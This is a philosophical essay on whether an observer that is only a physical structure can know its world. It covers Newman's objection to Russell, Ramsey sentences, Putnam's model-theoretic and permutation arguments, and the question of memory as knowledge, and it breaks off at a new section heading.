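# Can an observer who is nothing but a physical structure know the external world?

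## What would it mean for an observer to be nothing but a structure?

On a structural account of the observer, anything with the same structure as an observer is also an observer, with the same kind of mind. An observer here is anything that perceives its surroundings and remembers them. Its structure is the relations among its parts and how they change, leaving out what the parts are in themselves. The nerve cells in a brain would therefore matter only through their organisation, and a system made of something quite different but organised in the same way would have the same kind of mind.

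Many philosophers and physicists accept, often implicitly, some version of the view that an observer is nothing but a structure. The best-known objection is that this leaves out what experience feels like. Other critics argue that a purely structural mind could not refer to anything outside itself, or could not know anything about it, because the same structure fits many different worlds. The mathematician Max Newman made an early version of this argument in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's theory of scientific knowledge. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later argued something similar about words and thoughts. Most recently, the physicist Cristi Stoica argued from quantum theory in *Are observers reducible to structures?* (2023) that a structural observer's memories would match the world no better than chance.

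### Structure and isomorphism

On a railway line with three stations, an outbound train calls at Ashby, then Barton, then Colne. In a chain of command, a colonel outranks a captain, who outranks a sergeant. If we pair Ashby with the colonel, Barton with the captain and Colne with the sergeant, one station comes before another exactly when its partner outranks the other's partner. The two systems are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure.

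Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, give the usual set-theoretic definition. A structure S = ⟨U, R⟩ consists of a non-empty set U of objects and an ordered list R of relations among them. Two structures are isomorphic if some one-to-one mapping f pairs all their objects so that a₁, …, aₙ stand in a relation of one structure exactly when f(a₁), …, f(aₙ) stand in the corresponding relation of the other. The railway, the chain of command, three people of different heights and three suitcases of different weights all have the structure in which U = {a₁, a₂, a₃} and the only relation is the set of pairs ⟨a₁, a₂⟩, ⟨a₂, a₃⟩ and ⟨a₁, a₃⟩.

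Nothing specific to railways remains, because the objects are placeholders and the relation is only a list of pairs. Nobody could tell from the list whether it records the order of stations or the order of ranks. Naming the objects does not always settle which description was intended. In the standard example, the creatures with a heart are the same as the creatures with a kidney, so someone who knew only which creatures belonged to the set could not tell which description its author had in mind. Structure does rule out some descriptions. Frigg and Votsis point out that flatworms have a pharynx but neither a heart nor a kidney, so the description cannot be "creature with a pharynx".

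Some structures don't even determine which things pair with which. Suppose we ignore which way the trains run and keep only which stations are one stop apart, and ignore rank and keep only who deals directly with whom. Ashby can then be paired with either the colonel or the sergeant. Both pairings preserve every relation, so the structure gives no reason to prefer one. This is a small case of underdetermination, where even the whole description is consistent with several incompatible answers.

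Minds do things, so their structure has to include change. An order passing from colonel to captain to sergeant follows the same pattern as a train running from Ashby to Colne, but matching once would not give the two systems the same causal structure. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) also requires reliable transitions, meaning that if the system were in a given state, it would go on to the right next one, even if it never happens to enter that state.

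### Three routes to a structural observer

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is, whatever fills the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the stock example of pain. On this view, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. The firing of certain nerve fibres might fill that role in humans, but a Martian in which something made of silicon filled it would also be in pain. Likewise, on the reasoning in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), if memory's essential job is to keep information for later use, then whatever does that job is a memory.

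The philosopher David Lewis made functional definitions precise in a way that shows how far they are structural. His method takes a theory of pain and replaces every name of a mental state with a variable. The result is a claim that there are states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning. This is called a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who devised the technique. It contains no mental vocabulary, but it still uses ordinary names such as "bodily injury" and "wincing" for the mind's inputs and outputs. So the functionalist describes only the inside of the mind by its structure. Functionalists disagree about what counts as an input or output. "Long-arm" theories include external things such as fire engines, water and lemons, while "short-arm" theories stop at sensory receptors and motor nerves. A thoroughly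 structural account would go further than either and describe the lemons and the receptors by their relations too.

Computational theories of mind start from mental processes. They hold that the mind is a computing system and that reasoning and decision-making are computations, which neurons, silicon chips, or pulleys and levers could carry out equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* stresses that defenders mean this literally. The claim does not entail functionalism, though the two are easily confused. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that thinking is computation over symbols in an inner language, but his theory did not require that a belief be the belief it is because of its causal role.

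Chalmers's version does lead to a structural observer. It is based on a system's causal topology, the pattern of interaction among its parts, whatever they are made of. Some properties survive any change that preserves this pattern, but flying and digestion do not. An aeroplane can keep its causal topology while on the ground, and if metal parts replaced the stomach's own and kept the causal pattern, at some point no food would be broken down. Chalmers argues that most mental properties do survive, including conscious experience. Suppose that silicon circuits replaced someone's neurons a few at a time, each with the same inputs and outputs as the neuron it replaced. If the person's experience changed along the way, they could never notice, because noticing would alter the causal pattern. Chalmers considers such an unnoticeable change absurd.

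But Chalmers makes an exception for knowledge. If a system knows there is a table in the next room and is then moved to a house where there isn't one, it no longer knows this, although nothing inside it has changed.

Structural realism comes from the philosophy of science. Its modern revival had little to do with minds and began as an answer to a worry about discarded theories. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel explained light using an elastic solid ether. When James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field replaced this account, physics lost the solid ether but kept much of the mathematics. John Worrall argued in 1989 that science accumulates in this way, by passing on form rather than content from one theory to the next. The view has since split into two versions, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) credits to James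 Ladyman.

Epistemic structural realism, as Frigg and Votsis define it, sets a limit on knowledge: where the world is unobservable, we can learn its structure and nothing more. How much this concedes depends on what counts as unobservable. Worrall's concern was with things like the ether. Russell, in 1912, held that we are directly aware only of our own sense-data, so that even tables and chairs fell on the far side of the line and "remain unknown in their intrinsic nature". (A thing's intrinsic nature is what it is like in itself, apart from its relations to other things.)

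Ontic structural realism is a claim about what exists. Its most radical defenders hold that there are relations but no individual objects. More moderate defenders accept that objects exist but deny that they have any intrinsic properties, only relations. Critics object that a relation needs something to relate. One reply is that the related things always turn out, on further analysis, to be relational structures themselves.

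On the ontic view, there is nothing to anything except its relations, so there is nothing more to an observer. The epistemic view does not imply this by itself. It allows that things have intrinsic natures and does not rule out that these natures matter to minds; Russell thought that we know the intrinsic nature of our own sense-data. To conclude that an observer is only a structure, one needs a further premise, such as that whatever science cannot discover makes no difference to anything. Stoica (2025), in *What makes you an observer?*, suspects that many physicists reason roughly this way. Measurements yield ratios and theories are mathematical models, both consist of relations, and so physicists come to treat the nature of the related things as irrelevant. Applied to minds, the assumption becomes that if two worlds have isomorphic structures and obey the same laws of change, isomorphic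 systems in them are either both sentient or both not.

These routes lead to different kinds of structure. Chalmers's causal topology belongs to the system itself, while ontic structural realists mean the structure of the whole world, including every relation between the observer and the table in the next room. It is fairly easy to show that inner structure alone does not fix what someone knows, and Chalmers grants this. An argument that aims to refute structural accounts in general has to show that the structure of the whole world does not fix it either.

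### What a memory must do to count as knowledge

Stoica gives the example of a woman who remembers that there is a table in the corner of her kitchen and expects to find it if she goes and looks. For her memory to be knowledge, it has to be about her kitchen and that table, it has to be correct, and it has to be correct for a reason, not by accident.

Philosophers dispute whether all remembering is knowing. According to the epistemic theory of memory, anyone who remembers that something is so knows that it is so, and a false memory is only an apparent memory. Others say that merely seeming to recollect something counts as remembering it. The choice between these definitions matters little here, because both sides accept that a person can seem to recollect a falsehood but cannot know one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* makes clear. "Memory"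 can therefore mean the stored content, whether it is true or false.

The demand for a reason is harder to spell out. One proposal appeals to causes. According to *Causal Theories of Memory*, to remember something is to be in a state with an appropriate causal connection to an earlier experience, usually through a trace the experience left. Another proposal, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if the process that formed or preserved it tends to yield true beliefs. Both appeal to facts outside the woman's present state of mind. Internalists about justification reject that appeal and hold that two people with the same mental life have equally good reasons for their beliefs. The two could still differ in what they know, if only one of them has a table in her kitchen.

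A memory can accordingly fall short of knowledge in three ways:

- **No fixed reference.** Nothing makes the memory a memory of that table as opposed to something else. A slip of paper with the pairs ⟨a₁, a₂⟩, ⟨a₂, a₃⟩ and ⟨a₁, a₃⟩ on it is neither right nor wrong about the railway until something ties a₁ to Ashby.
- **False content.** The memory is about the kitchen, and the kitchen has no table.
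- **Truth by luck.** The memory is about the kitchen and there is a table in the corner, but the woman only dreamed of one, and a neighbour happened to deliver it this morning.

These faults are distinct, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. A memory that refers to nothing in particular cannot be false, because a false memory must refer to something. Repairing one fault may also leave the others in place. For example, a causal link to the right kitchen might settle what the memory is about without making it true.

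Critics of structural accounts allege different failures. Newman's objection and Putnam's argument that words have too many admissible interpretations both concern reference. The sceptical story of a brain in a vat, fed false appearances by a computer, raises the possibility that the content of an observer's thoughts is false, though Putnam's answer to it also depends on reference. Stoica argues that most systems with the structure of a given observer would have false memories, and that the rest would be right only by accident.

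### The form the arguments share

With some loss of detail, one can put the case against the structural observer in five steps:

1. The same structure fits many different worlds.
2. Nothing structural selects one of those worlds as the observer's own.
3. So a purely structural mind could not refer to its own world, or could not know anything about it.
4. We do refer to our world, and we know a good deal about it.
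5. So we are more than structure.

*Sentient observers and the ontology of spacetime* (2024) presents a theorem that observers reducible to structure would be ignorant of every property of the external world. It then observes that we know many such properties, and concludes that some "observer-like structures" are not observers. An observer-like structure is anything isomorphic to an observer, whether or not it is conscious. If the conclusion is right, two systems could match in every relation even though only one of them has a mind.

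The older arguments match the pattern less closely. Newman attacked a theory of what science can tell us, and his objection applies to minds only if we also assume that a mind has only structure to connect it to the world. The arguments also differ on what it takes for a structure to "fit" a world. Newman requires only that the world contain the right number of objects. Putnam changes which objects words refer to while keeping the same sentences true. Stoica changes which mathematical quantities count as positions and requires the law of change to keep its form.

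A defender of structural accounts could most obviously reject the claim that nothing structural selects a world, since causal history seems able to do so. The dispute is then over whether causal history is part of the structure and, if it is, whether the rival worlds contain an exact counterpart of it. A defender could also deny that we know our world. Few people would do so willingly, but a sceptic would, and could accept the earlier steps as an argument for scepticism that implies nothing about what minds are.

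## How much is known about a world if only its structure is known?

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell first defended in detail his view that we know the external world's structure but not its intrinsic nature. He started from percepts, his word for the patches of colour, noises and feelings of hardness that we experience. We know the qualities of our percepts directly and infer everything else as their cause. Russell asked how much this inference can establish.

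Russell assumed that different percepts have different stimuli, a stimulus being the physical event just outside the sense organ. If someone hears two notes at once, two different things must have reached the ear. The notes we hear also run from low to high, so their stimuli must be ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch, though we can't infer what that property is. According to Russell, we can infer something about the physical world from the fact that blue looks different from red, but nothing from how blue itself looks. Similarly, a gramophone record has the same structure as the music, although its grooves are nothing like sounds. Russell also held that we can infer from a recollection only that the past event had the same structure, or nearly the same.

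The structure of our percepts matches the structure of the world imperfectly. A man half a mile away can frown without looking any different to us, so the world may contain structure that our percepts lack. But wherever two percepts differ, something in the world should differ too. Frigg and Votsis defend assumptions of this kind on practical grounds, arguing that no animal could learn to avoid tigers if the same tiger looked different every time. Russell concluded that the right attitude to the physical world was "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties".

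### Newman's proof

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, found the inference from percepts to structure plausible enough, but objected that its conclusion is almost empty. He argued that if we know only the world's structure, we can claim only that some relation R gives its objects a certain structure W, and we can't say what R is.

Suppose that there are three unseen objects, p, q and r, and that a theory describes them as a chain, in which the first comes before the second and third, and the second before the third. The theory leaves open what "before" means. It might be "earlier than", "heavier than" or something nobody has thought of. All the theory requires is that some relation or other puts the objects in a chain. The following list of ordered pairs does so:

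⟨p, q⟩, ⟨q, r⟩, ⟨p, r⟩

On Russell's own definition, a relation is in effect such a list of pairs. So the relation exists and the theory is true, without anyone finding out anything about p, q and r. The three objects can be ordered in six ways, and each ordering gives a different list that forms a chain. The same objects also form a loop under the relation ⟨p, q⟩, ⟨q, r⟩, ⟨r, p⟩, so a rival theory that describes them as a loop is true too, and the two theories don't disagree. The chain theory could be wrong only about the number of objects, since no list of pairs can make a three-member chain out of two things.

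The general proof is no harder. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, sets it out as follows. Let U be the set of objects in the structure W, and let V be a set of things in the world with at least as many members. Pair each member u of U with a different member f(u) of V. Then, for each relation Rᵢ in W, define a relation on V:

Rᵢ′ = {⟨f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)⟩ : ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is in Rᵢ}

By this definition, f(a₁), …, f(aₙ) stand in Rᵢ′ exactly when a₁, …, aₙ stand in Rᵢ, so the two structures are isomorphic. The whole of V has structure W if U and V have the same number of members, and part of V has it if V has more.

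Structure still matters when we know which relation we are talking about. The claim that p, q and r form a chain in order of weight, for example, is false if all three weigh the same. Newman's illustration was a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A has never met C and B has never met D. A map of four dots joined in a ring would represent their acquaintance correctly, and it would be wrong if A also knew C. But if the map represented only "some relation" among the four people, its accuracy would not depend on whether A knew C.

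Newman thought that physics clearly discovers more than how many things there are, and he used atoms to show it. On his account, to say that matter consists of atoms is to say that it falls into groups that we can describe one at a time and then treat as single units. The London Underground is atomic in this sense, because one can draw a plan of each station and then a map on which every station is a dot. The claim that matter is atomic is only about structure, yet we need evidence to know whether it is true, whereas on Russell's theory it would be true as long as there were enough things.

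Russell conceded at once. In a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, he agreed that his statements that we know only the physical world's structure were "either false or trivial", and he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He added that knowing the number of things in the world is not completely trivial, at least if that number is finite. He also said that he had never really meant what he wrote. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space and time, so that a percept could overlap with an event nobody perceives, and he regarded overlap as a relation we can perceive. Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) that the printed letter is missing a crucial "not", and that restoring it changes our picture of how Russell saw the challenge. Russell's later work doesn't settle the matter, because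 he never published a reply, as Grattan-Guinness reports in *Logic, Topology and Physics* (2012).

### The same problem for scientific theories

Few philosophers took notice of Newman's paper until William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived it in an article of 1985. In a version of that article, *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, they apply it to theories written as Ramsey sentences. These are the sentences David Lewis used to define mental states, with variables in place of names such as "pain". For a scientific theory, one keeps the words for things we can observe and replaces the theoretical words. If T is a theory with theoretical terms P₁, …, Pₘ and observational terms Q₁, …, Qₙ, its Ramsey sentence is

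∃X₁ … ∃Xₘ T(X₁, …, Xₘ; Q₁, …, Qₙ)

or, in words, "there are some properties and relations that are connected with each other, and with what we observe, in the way T describes".

The philosopher Grover Maxwell used a small theory about radium as an example. According to the theory, if anything is a radium atom and decays, then a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. Its Ramsey sentence is that there are two properties such that, if anything has both, the counter clicks. This is true whether or not radium exists, because we can choose two properties that nothing has together, and then there is no case in which the counter should have clicked and didn't. A real theory of radium would also require that such atoms exist, decay at a certain rate, and turn into something else. One might hope that enough of these requirements would make the Ramsey sentence a serious claim about the unobservable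 world.

Demopoulos and Friedman argue that it does not. They conclude that if a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, so long as there are enough objects. Two theories that agree about everything observable would then be equally true, however differently they describe what cannot be observed. Russell wanted to reject phenomenalism, the view that statements about the physical world can be reduced to statements about perception, but on this argument his own view ended up very close to it.

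Jeff Ketland gave a more exact version in 2004. His theorem, as Frigg and Votsis present it, is that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if there is an interpretation that makes the theory true, matches the world in everything observable, and contains the right number of unobservable objects. A single interpretation has to meet all three requirements. People often misstate the theorem as requiring only that the theory's observable consequences are true and that the right number of things exist, but in some cases both conditions hold and the Ramsey sentence is still false. Even so, the only thing the Ramsey sentence adds about the unobservable world is how many objects it contains, and often it leaves that open too, because most theories are true under interpretations of several different sizes.

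Steven French and James Ladyman have suggested that the problem comes from treating theories as sentences and would disappear if we treated them as collections of mathematical models. Peter Ainsworth replied that Newman's argument never depended on language, and he proved that the version with models leads to the same result. Models are structures, so the proof about p, q and r applies to them directly.

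All these theories keep their observational terms, just as Russell let us know the qualities of our percepts. A thoroughly structural account of an observer can't do this, because it describes experience by its relations too. Rudolf Carnap attempted something similar in 1928. Demopoulos and Friedman describe how he built all the concepts of science from a single relation of remembered similarity between experiences, and then tried to define even that relation as the one with a certain structure. Carnap saw that if you shuffle the experiences and redraw the relation to match, you get a different relation with the same structure, so the definition doesn't pick out just one. He therefore restricted it to "founded" relations, those that correspond to something natural that we can experience, and suggested that "founded" might be a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman think it absurd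 to call this logic, and they seem right, since we can't learn from logic which relations people can experience.

### Which repairs are still structuralist?

Carnap's restriction is one form of the most common reply to Newman, that an arbitrary list of pairs isn't a real relation. Newman considered this reply and thought its requirement too easy to satisfy. Suppose we already know one structure that four events have, and we use a map of it to name them a, α, β and γ. The relation that links a to each of the other three, and links nothing else, can be given as a list of pairs, and it is also the relation of having names from different alphabets, which is real, though trivial. A real relation can be found in the same way for any number of events and any structure.

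*Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* offers a way to discount such tricks by preferring the structure that observation yielded first to any structure later derived from it. This would rule out the alphabets, since the names came from an earlier map. But this rule only helps us choose between descriptions we already have, and doesn't explain what we know about a relation when we know only its structure.

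Newman thought defenders would have to say instead that the relation is an important one. He could see no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they hold between. More recent defenders appeal to natural or causal relations. Lewis also used the idea of natural relations to explain how words refer. If we accept such a restriction, structural claims have content again, because we can't tell whether some causal relation puts p, q and r in a chain just by counting them. Newman pointed out that a defender would still need evidence that some structures have no relation of the favoured kind, but for causal relations this seems a modest demand.

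This works only if we understand "causal" or "natural" in some way that isn't structural. If we replace "causal" with another variable, the claim becomes "there is a relation of some kind or other", and any list will again satisfy it. A view that relies on a non-structural understanding is no longer pure structuralism, but it may be quite close, since someone could know that a relation is natural without knowing which relation it is. Stathis Psillos doubts that even this view is stable, because we may be unable to tell natural relations from unnatural ones without knowing something about them beyond their structure.

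Russell's solution was to keep at least one relation that we know from experience, as Newman had already proposed at the end of his paper. If we know directly what it is for two unperceived events to be next to each other in space and time, then "the events form a chain in which each is next to the following one" is a substantial claim. According to Grattan-Guinness, Russell took this approach in *Human Knowledge* (1948), where he relied on contiguity, which we know from sight and touch, and on compresence, the relation between two parts of a single experience. Russell now held that a claim about the geometry of space-time has empirical content only if the relation that orders the events comes from experience.

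Russell openly gives up pure structuralism by allowing that we can know one relation directly. Newman asked at the time why we couldn't then know others directly too. Demopoulos and Friedman complain that Russell never explained how we could be acquainted with a relation that reaches beyond our percepts. He allowed such acquaintance only because he now needed it, although his earlier theory had ruled it out.

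Pierre Cruse's version of the reply depends less on Russell's theory of acquaintance. We can see that one thing is larger than another, and we can also apply "larger than" to molecules or describe a molecule as an octahedron. Cruse would therefore keep these terms in the Ramsey sentence even where they apply to things too small to see, and Ketland's theorem then no longer holds. But Ainsworth proved a similar theorem for this case. We can now learn from the Ramsey sentence that unseen objects have certain familiar shapes and sizes, but we still learn nothing about relations that we cannot observe between any objects. Here too, whatever we learn beyond the number of objects depends on terms that we understand without the help of structure.

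Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi (2006) proposed adding to the language instead. Scientific theories describe which properties occur together, and also which ones must, or would if things were different. Melia and Saatsi would therefore include expressions such as "it is physically necessary that" and "lawfully correlated with" in the Ramsey sentence. This blocks the proof because, although one can always list the events that in fact follow one another, listing them doesn't make it a law that they do.

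This is perhaps the most natural repair for a structural account of minds, since Chalmers's causal structure already covers what a system would do as well as what it does. Frigg and Votsis object that Melia and Saatsi treat the new expressions as part of logic without making clear what justifies this. If necessity does belong to logic, the view is still pure structuralism. But if necessity is a feature of the world that we have to understand in some other way, "lawfully correlated" gives the view one non-structural ingredient, as "causal" did.

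Votsis denies that any repair is needed. We know from arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but if we count the objects in a pile of 133 and a pile of 123 and get 256, we have still learned something about the piles. In the same way, he argues, set theory guarantees that the world has every structure its number of objects allows, but we arrive at a particular one through observation. We find relations among the things we observe, extract their structure, and infer that the corresponding relations among the unobserved causes have the same structure.

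The comparison only partly works. Counting a pile of objects is informative because the pile might have contained a different number. But a set with enough members must have structure W under some relation. Votsis's claim can therefore be false only if it concerns a particular relation. He means the relation among stimuli that causes the relation we perceive. This makes his claim informative, but it relies on causation, and Newman had warned Russell about this. Russell could call the relation that orders the world "causal continuity", but if he knew anything about what those words meant beyond the structure, he knew something non-structural.

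Votsis could reply that his view is structuralist in the sense that matters, because although we pick out a relation by its effects on us, we learn only the structure of the relation itself. Following W. V. Quine, he argues that we can never single out the relations in the world uniquely, since every attempt to specify what we mean relies on more words that need interpreting. His position is reasonable, and weaker than the one Newman refuted. Newman's proof concerns someone who has only a structural description of the world, so it does not apply to someone whom the world also affects, provided that being affected by one thing rather than another can help determine what the description is about.

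## Can structure fix what thoughts refer to?

Newman's proof concerned relations that nobody can observe. About fifty years later, Putnam argued that the same difficulty arises for ordinary words such as "cat" and for the thoughts we express with them. He set out the argument in *Realism and Reason* (1977) and developed it in *Models and Reality* (1980).

Putnam's target was metaphysical realism. As Norton-Smith explains in *A Consideration of Hilary Putnam*, a metaphysical realist holds at least that the world is independent of anyone's representation of it, and that a definite relation connects our words with pieces of that world. Putnam took the distinctive consequence of this view to be that even an ideal theory might be false. Such a theory would agree with everything we could observe and have every other virtue scientists look for, but the realist thinks the world might still differ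 from its description.

Putnam thought that two groups of philosophers could escape his arguments. Platonists credit the mind with a special power to grasp things such as sets and meanings, while verificationists replace truth with proof or evidence. His arguments still apply to moderate realists, who want true sentences to match an independent world but don't believe in special powers. Anyone who thinks that a mind is a physical structure and can describe an independent world is a moderate realist in this sense.

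According to Putnam, moderate realists can use two kinds of constraint to explain what our words refer to. Theoretical constraints come from the sentences we accept and the standards we expect a theory to meet. Operational constraints come from what we observe and measure. Putnam gave three arguments that these constraints do not settle what our words refer to.

### The Löwenheim–Skolem argument

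In a first-order theory, "all" and "some" range over objects, but not over properties or sets of those objects. A model of a theory is an interpretation that makes all its sentences true. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, any first-order theory that has a model has a countable one, meaning a model whose objects we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Even set theory has a model with only countably many objects, if it has a model at all. Yet one of its theorems, proved by Georg Cantor, is that the set of real numbers is uncountable, meaning that no relation pairs off the real numbers with the whole numbers. Thoralf Skolem explained in 1922 why this isn't a contradiction. When we interpret the theorem in the countable model, "no relation" covers only the relations in that model, and the relation that pairs off the model's real numbers with the whole numbers lies outside it.

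So the axioms of set theory don't determine what "uncountable" means. Putnam argued that our understanding of the word doesn't either. For someone who doesn't believe in special mental powers, he suggested, understanding a word can only be a matter of how we use it, and even our whole use of language leaves the meaning open. Suppose we add to set theory the rest of science and the measured values of a countable infinity of physical quantities, as precise as you like, at every point of space and time with rational coordinates. These are still only countably many facts, and a stronger form of the theorem provides a countable model in which they all hold.

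Putnam used the question of whether every set is constructible as an example. Roughly, a set is constructible if a certain step-by-step procedure that Kurt Gödel described would eventually define it. Gödel came to believe that some sets aren't constructible. Putnam proved that the usual axioms, together with the statement that every set is constructible, have a model containing any countable collection of real numbers we choose. If we choose the results of all our measurements, the model agrees with all of them, and every set in it is constructible. If theory and measurement alone give "set" its meaning, nothing makes this model the wrong one, so there is nothing to make Gödel's belief true.

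Norton-Smith objects that a total theory of the world need not be first-order. We could state it in second-order logic, where "all" can also range over properties and where the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem fails. Putnam answers that second-order sentences also have unintended interpretations, in which "all properties" covers only some properties. A realist would still have to explain what makes us mean all of them.

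This argument is a weaker objection to an account of minds than it seems. In the stronger form of the theorem, the countable model is part of the original model, and every predicate keeps its meaning within that part, so "cat" still applies only to cats. At worst, a structural observer could not have definite thoughts about uncountable infinities, but it could still remember a table.

### The argument from completeness

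Gödel proved in 1930 that every consistent first-order theory has a model. Putnam applied this result to an ideal theory of the world, in four steps:

1. The ideal theory is consistent, so it has a model. The objects in this model could be anything, such as numbers.
2. The theory has a term for every observable thing, so the model contains a stand-in for each of them. We replace each stand-in with the thing itself, putting a certain chair, for example, where the model had the number 7.
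3. The theory agrees with all our observations, so words such as "red", "hard" and "touches" now apply to the right observable things.
4. Every sentence of the theory is still true, because we have only exchanged some objects for others.

The things that count as electrons in this model need not be anything like electrons. But the model satisfies every theoretical and operational constraint, and Putnam asks what else could make an interpretation the one we intend. If nothing else could, then the ideal theory is true on every intended interpretation and therefore true, and the realist's claim that it might be false no longer makes sense.

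Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that this argument needs very little mathematics and credits Newman with anticipating it. The theory doesn't have to be ideal either, since by the same reasoning any consistent theory of everything would be true of any large enough world, however badly the theorists had gone wrong. Lewis finds this conclusion so incredible that he thinks one of the premises must be false.

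Norton-Smith also objects that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, so a realist can still distinguish truth from what an ideal theory implies. This is correct, but it doesn't show that an ideal theory might be false, as realists held, because a theory can omit many truths without containing any falsehoods.

Putnam went further than Newman by asking which words have a fixed reference. The argument so far assumes that we can refer to chairs. But if an ideal theory only has to predict our sensations correctly, then "chair" and "cat" are theoretical terms like "electron", and they refer to different things in different models. Russell would have exempted words for our own sensations, since he thought we know those directly. Putnam doubted even this, because yesterday's sensations are no longer present, and anyone who speaks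 of them now has to rely on theory to pick them out. He concluded that, without special mental powers, it seems impossible to give any term a definite reference.

### The permutation proof

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam gave a simpler argument that uses only the things that actually exist and changes which of them our words refer to. Take any interpretation I of a language, with a domain D of objects. Let p be a permutation of D, which means a one-to-one map of D onto itself. Now define a new interpretation J as follows:

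- If a name refers to a under I, it refers to p(a) under J.
- If a predicate applies to a₁, …, aₙ under I, it applies to p(a₁), …, p(aₙ) under J, and it applies to nothing else.

Every sentence has the same truth value under J as under I. The proof starts with a simple sentence "n is F", where n refers to a under I and to p(a) under J. If the sentence is true under I, then F applies to a under I, so F applies to p(a) under J, and the sentence is true under J. Conversely, if the sentence is true under J, then p(a) = p(b) for some b that F applies to under I. Since p is one-to-one, a = b, so the sentence is also true under I. The same reasoning covers relations, including identity, because p(a) = p(b) exactly when a = b.

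Sentences that contain "not", "and" or "or" also have the same truth value under I and J, because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. For "everything is F", if F applies to every object under I, then under J it applies to p(a) for every object a. Since p maps D onto the whole of D, F then applies to every object under J too. The converse holds because p is one-to-one. The same reasoning covers sentences with several quantifiers if we let a variable stand for p(a) under J wherever it stands for a under I.

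For example, suppose a domain contains four objects: Felix the cat, Rex the dog, a mat, and someone's memory of Felix. Let p send Felix to Rex, Rex to the mat, the mat to Felix, and the memory to itself.

| Expression | Refers or applies to, under I | Refers or applies to, under J |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the mat |
| "cat" | Felix | Rex |
| "dog" | Rex | the mat |
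| "mat" | the mat | Felix |
| "memory" | the memory | the memory |
| "sits on" | ⟨Felix, the mat⟩ | ⟨Rex, Felix⟩ |
| "barks at" | ⟨Rex, Felix⟩ | ⟨the mat, Rex⟩ |
| "caused" | ⟨Felix, the memory⟩ | ⟨Rex, the memory⟩ |

"Felix sits on a mat" is true under I. It is also true under J, where "Felix" refers to Rex, "mat" applies to Felix, and "sits on" applies to Rex and Felix, in that order. "Felix barks at Rex" is false under both. There are 24 ways to permute four objects, and each gives a different interpretation of these words, but every sentence built from them has the same truth value under all 24.

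Some vocabulary keeps the same meaning under every permutation. Sher's examples in *The model-theoretic argument* include identity, "some", and words for how many things there are. So "There are exactly four things" means the same on all 24 interpretations. This agrees with Newman's result that we can learn only the number of objects from pure structure. Sher also notes that the same sentences are true in isomorphic models in any logic with the usual kind of semantics. So a realist who adopts second-order logic to escape the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem gains nothing here.

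The table might still seem incomplete, because it describes only how things are. We also know what would be true if Felix got off the mat, and perhaps the interpretations would differ in that case.

Putnam's most famous example meets this objection. Abbott and Hauser (1995) summarise it in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*. We reinterpret "cat" and "mat" differently in different possible worlds, or ways things might have been. In any world where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words keep their usual reference. In all other worlds, the new interpretation uses quarks to make "a cat is on a mat" false, since no cat is on a mat there. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds as before. But our own world contains both cats on mats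 and cherries on trees, so under this interpretation our word "cat" refers to cherries.

The example deals with a single sentence. The appendix to Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) gives the general proof, which applies the permutation proof separately in every possible world. We permute the things that exist in each world and redefine the predicates there to match. As long as some predicate applies to some things and not others in at least one world, a different interpretation makes the same sentences true in every world. So reference isn't fixed even if we know all the circumstances in which each sentence would be true.

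### Thoughts as uninterpreted sentences

Putnam himself applied this reasoning to minds. Cognitive psychologists often compared the brain to a computer that works in an inner language, "mentalese", and uses it to represent its surroundings. If mentalese describes the surroundings, its predicates must apply to things outside the head. But suppose the brain understands mentalese only by having a program for using it. Putnam pointed out that a program refers only to what is inside the computer. It can determine which inner sentence follows which, but not that a certain inner predicate applies to cats.

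The same is true of any mind whose inner states have only their relations to one another. Its thoughts are like the sentences in the table before anyone has chosen between I and J. We can describe how these thoughts lead to one another and which of them conflict, and even add that they are all true, but none of this changes when we permute the objects they are about.

A mind in this position would not be deceived. Stoica's example is a woman who remembers a table in the corner of her kitchen. A permutation might make this memory refer to a tree in the garden, with suitable changes to what she means by "corner", "kitchen" and "looking". Her memory is still true on this interpretation, and when she looks, she finds what she expected. But if she is only a structure of inner states, there seems to be no fact about which interpretation is correct. Her memory would then have no fixed reference,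 so it would not be knowledge, even though it is never false.

This conclusion depends on how much the structural account leaves out. It applies to a computational theory that mentions only the steps of the program, but not directly to the "long-arm" functionalist, who uses tables and lemons to define mental states. An ontic structural realist can also object, because the relation between the woman's memory and her table is part of the structure of the whole world. Both would probably say that her memory is about the table because the table caused it.

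### Is a causal theory "just more theory"?

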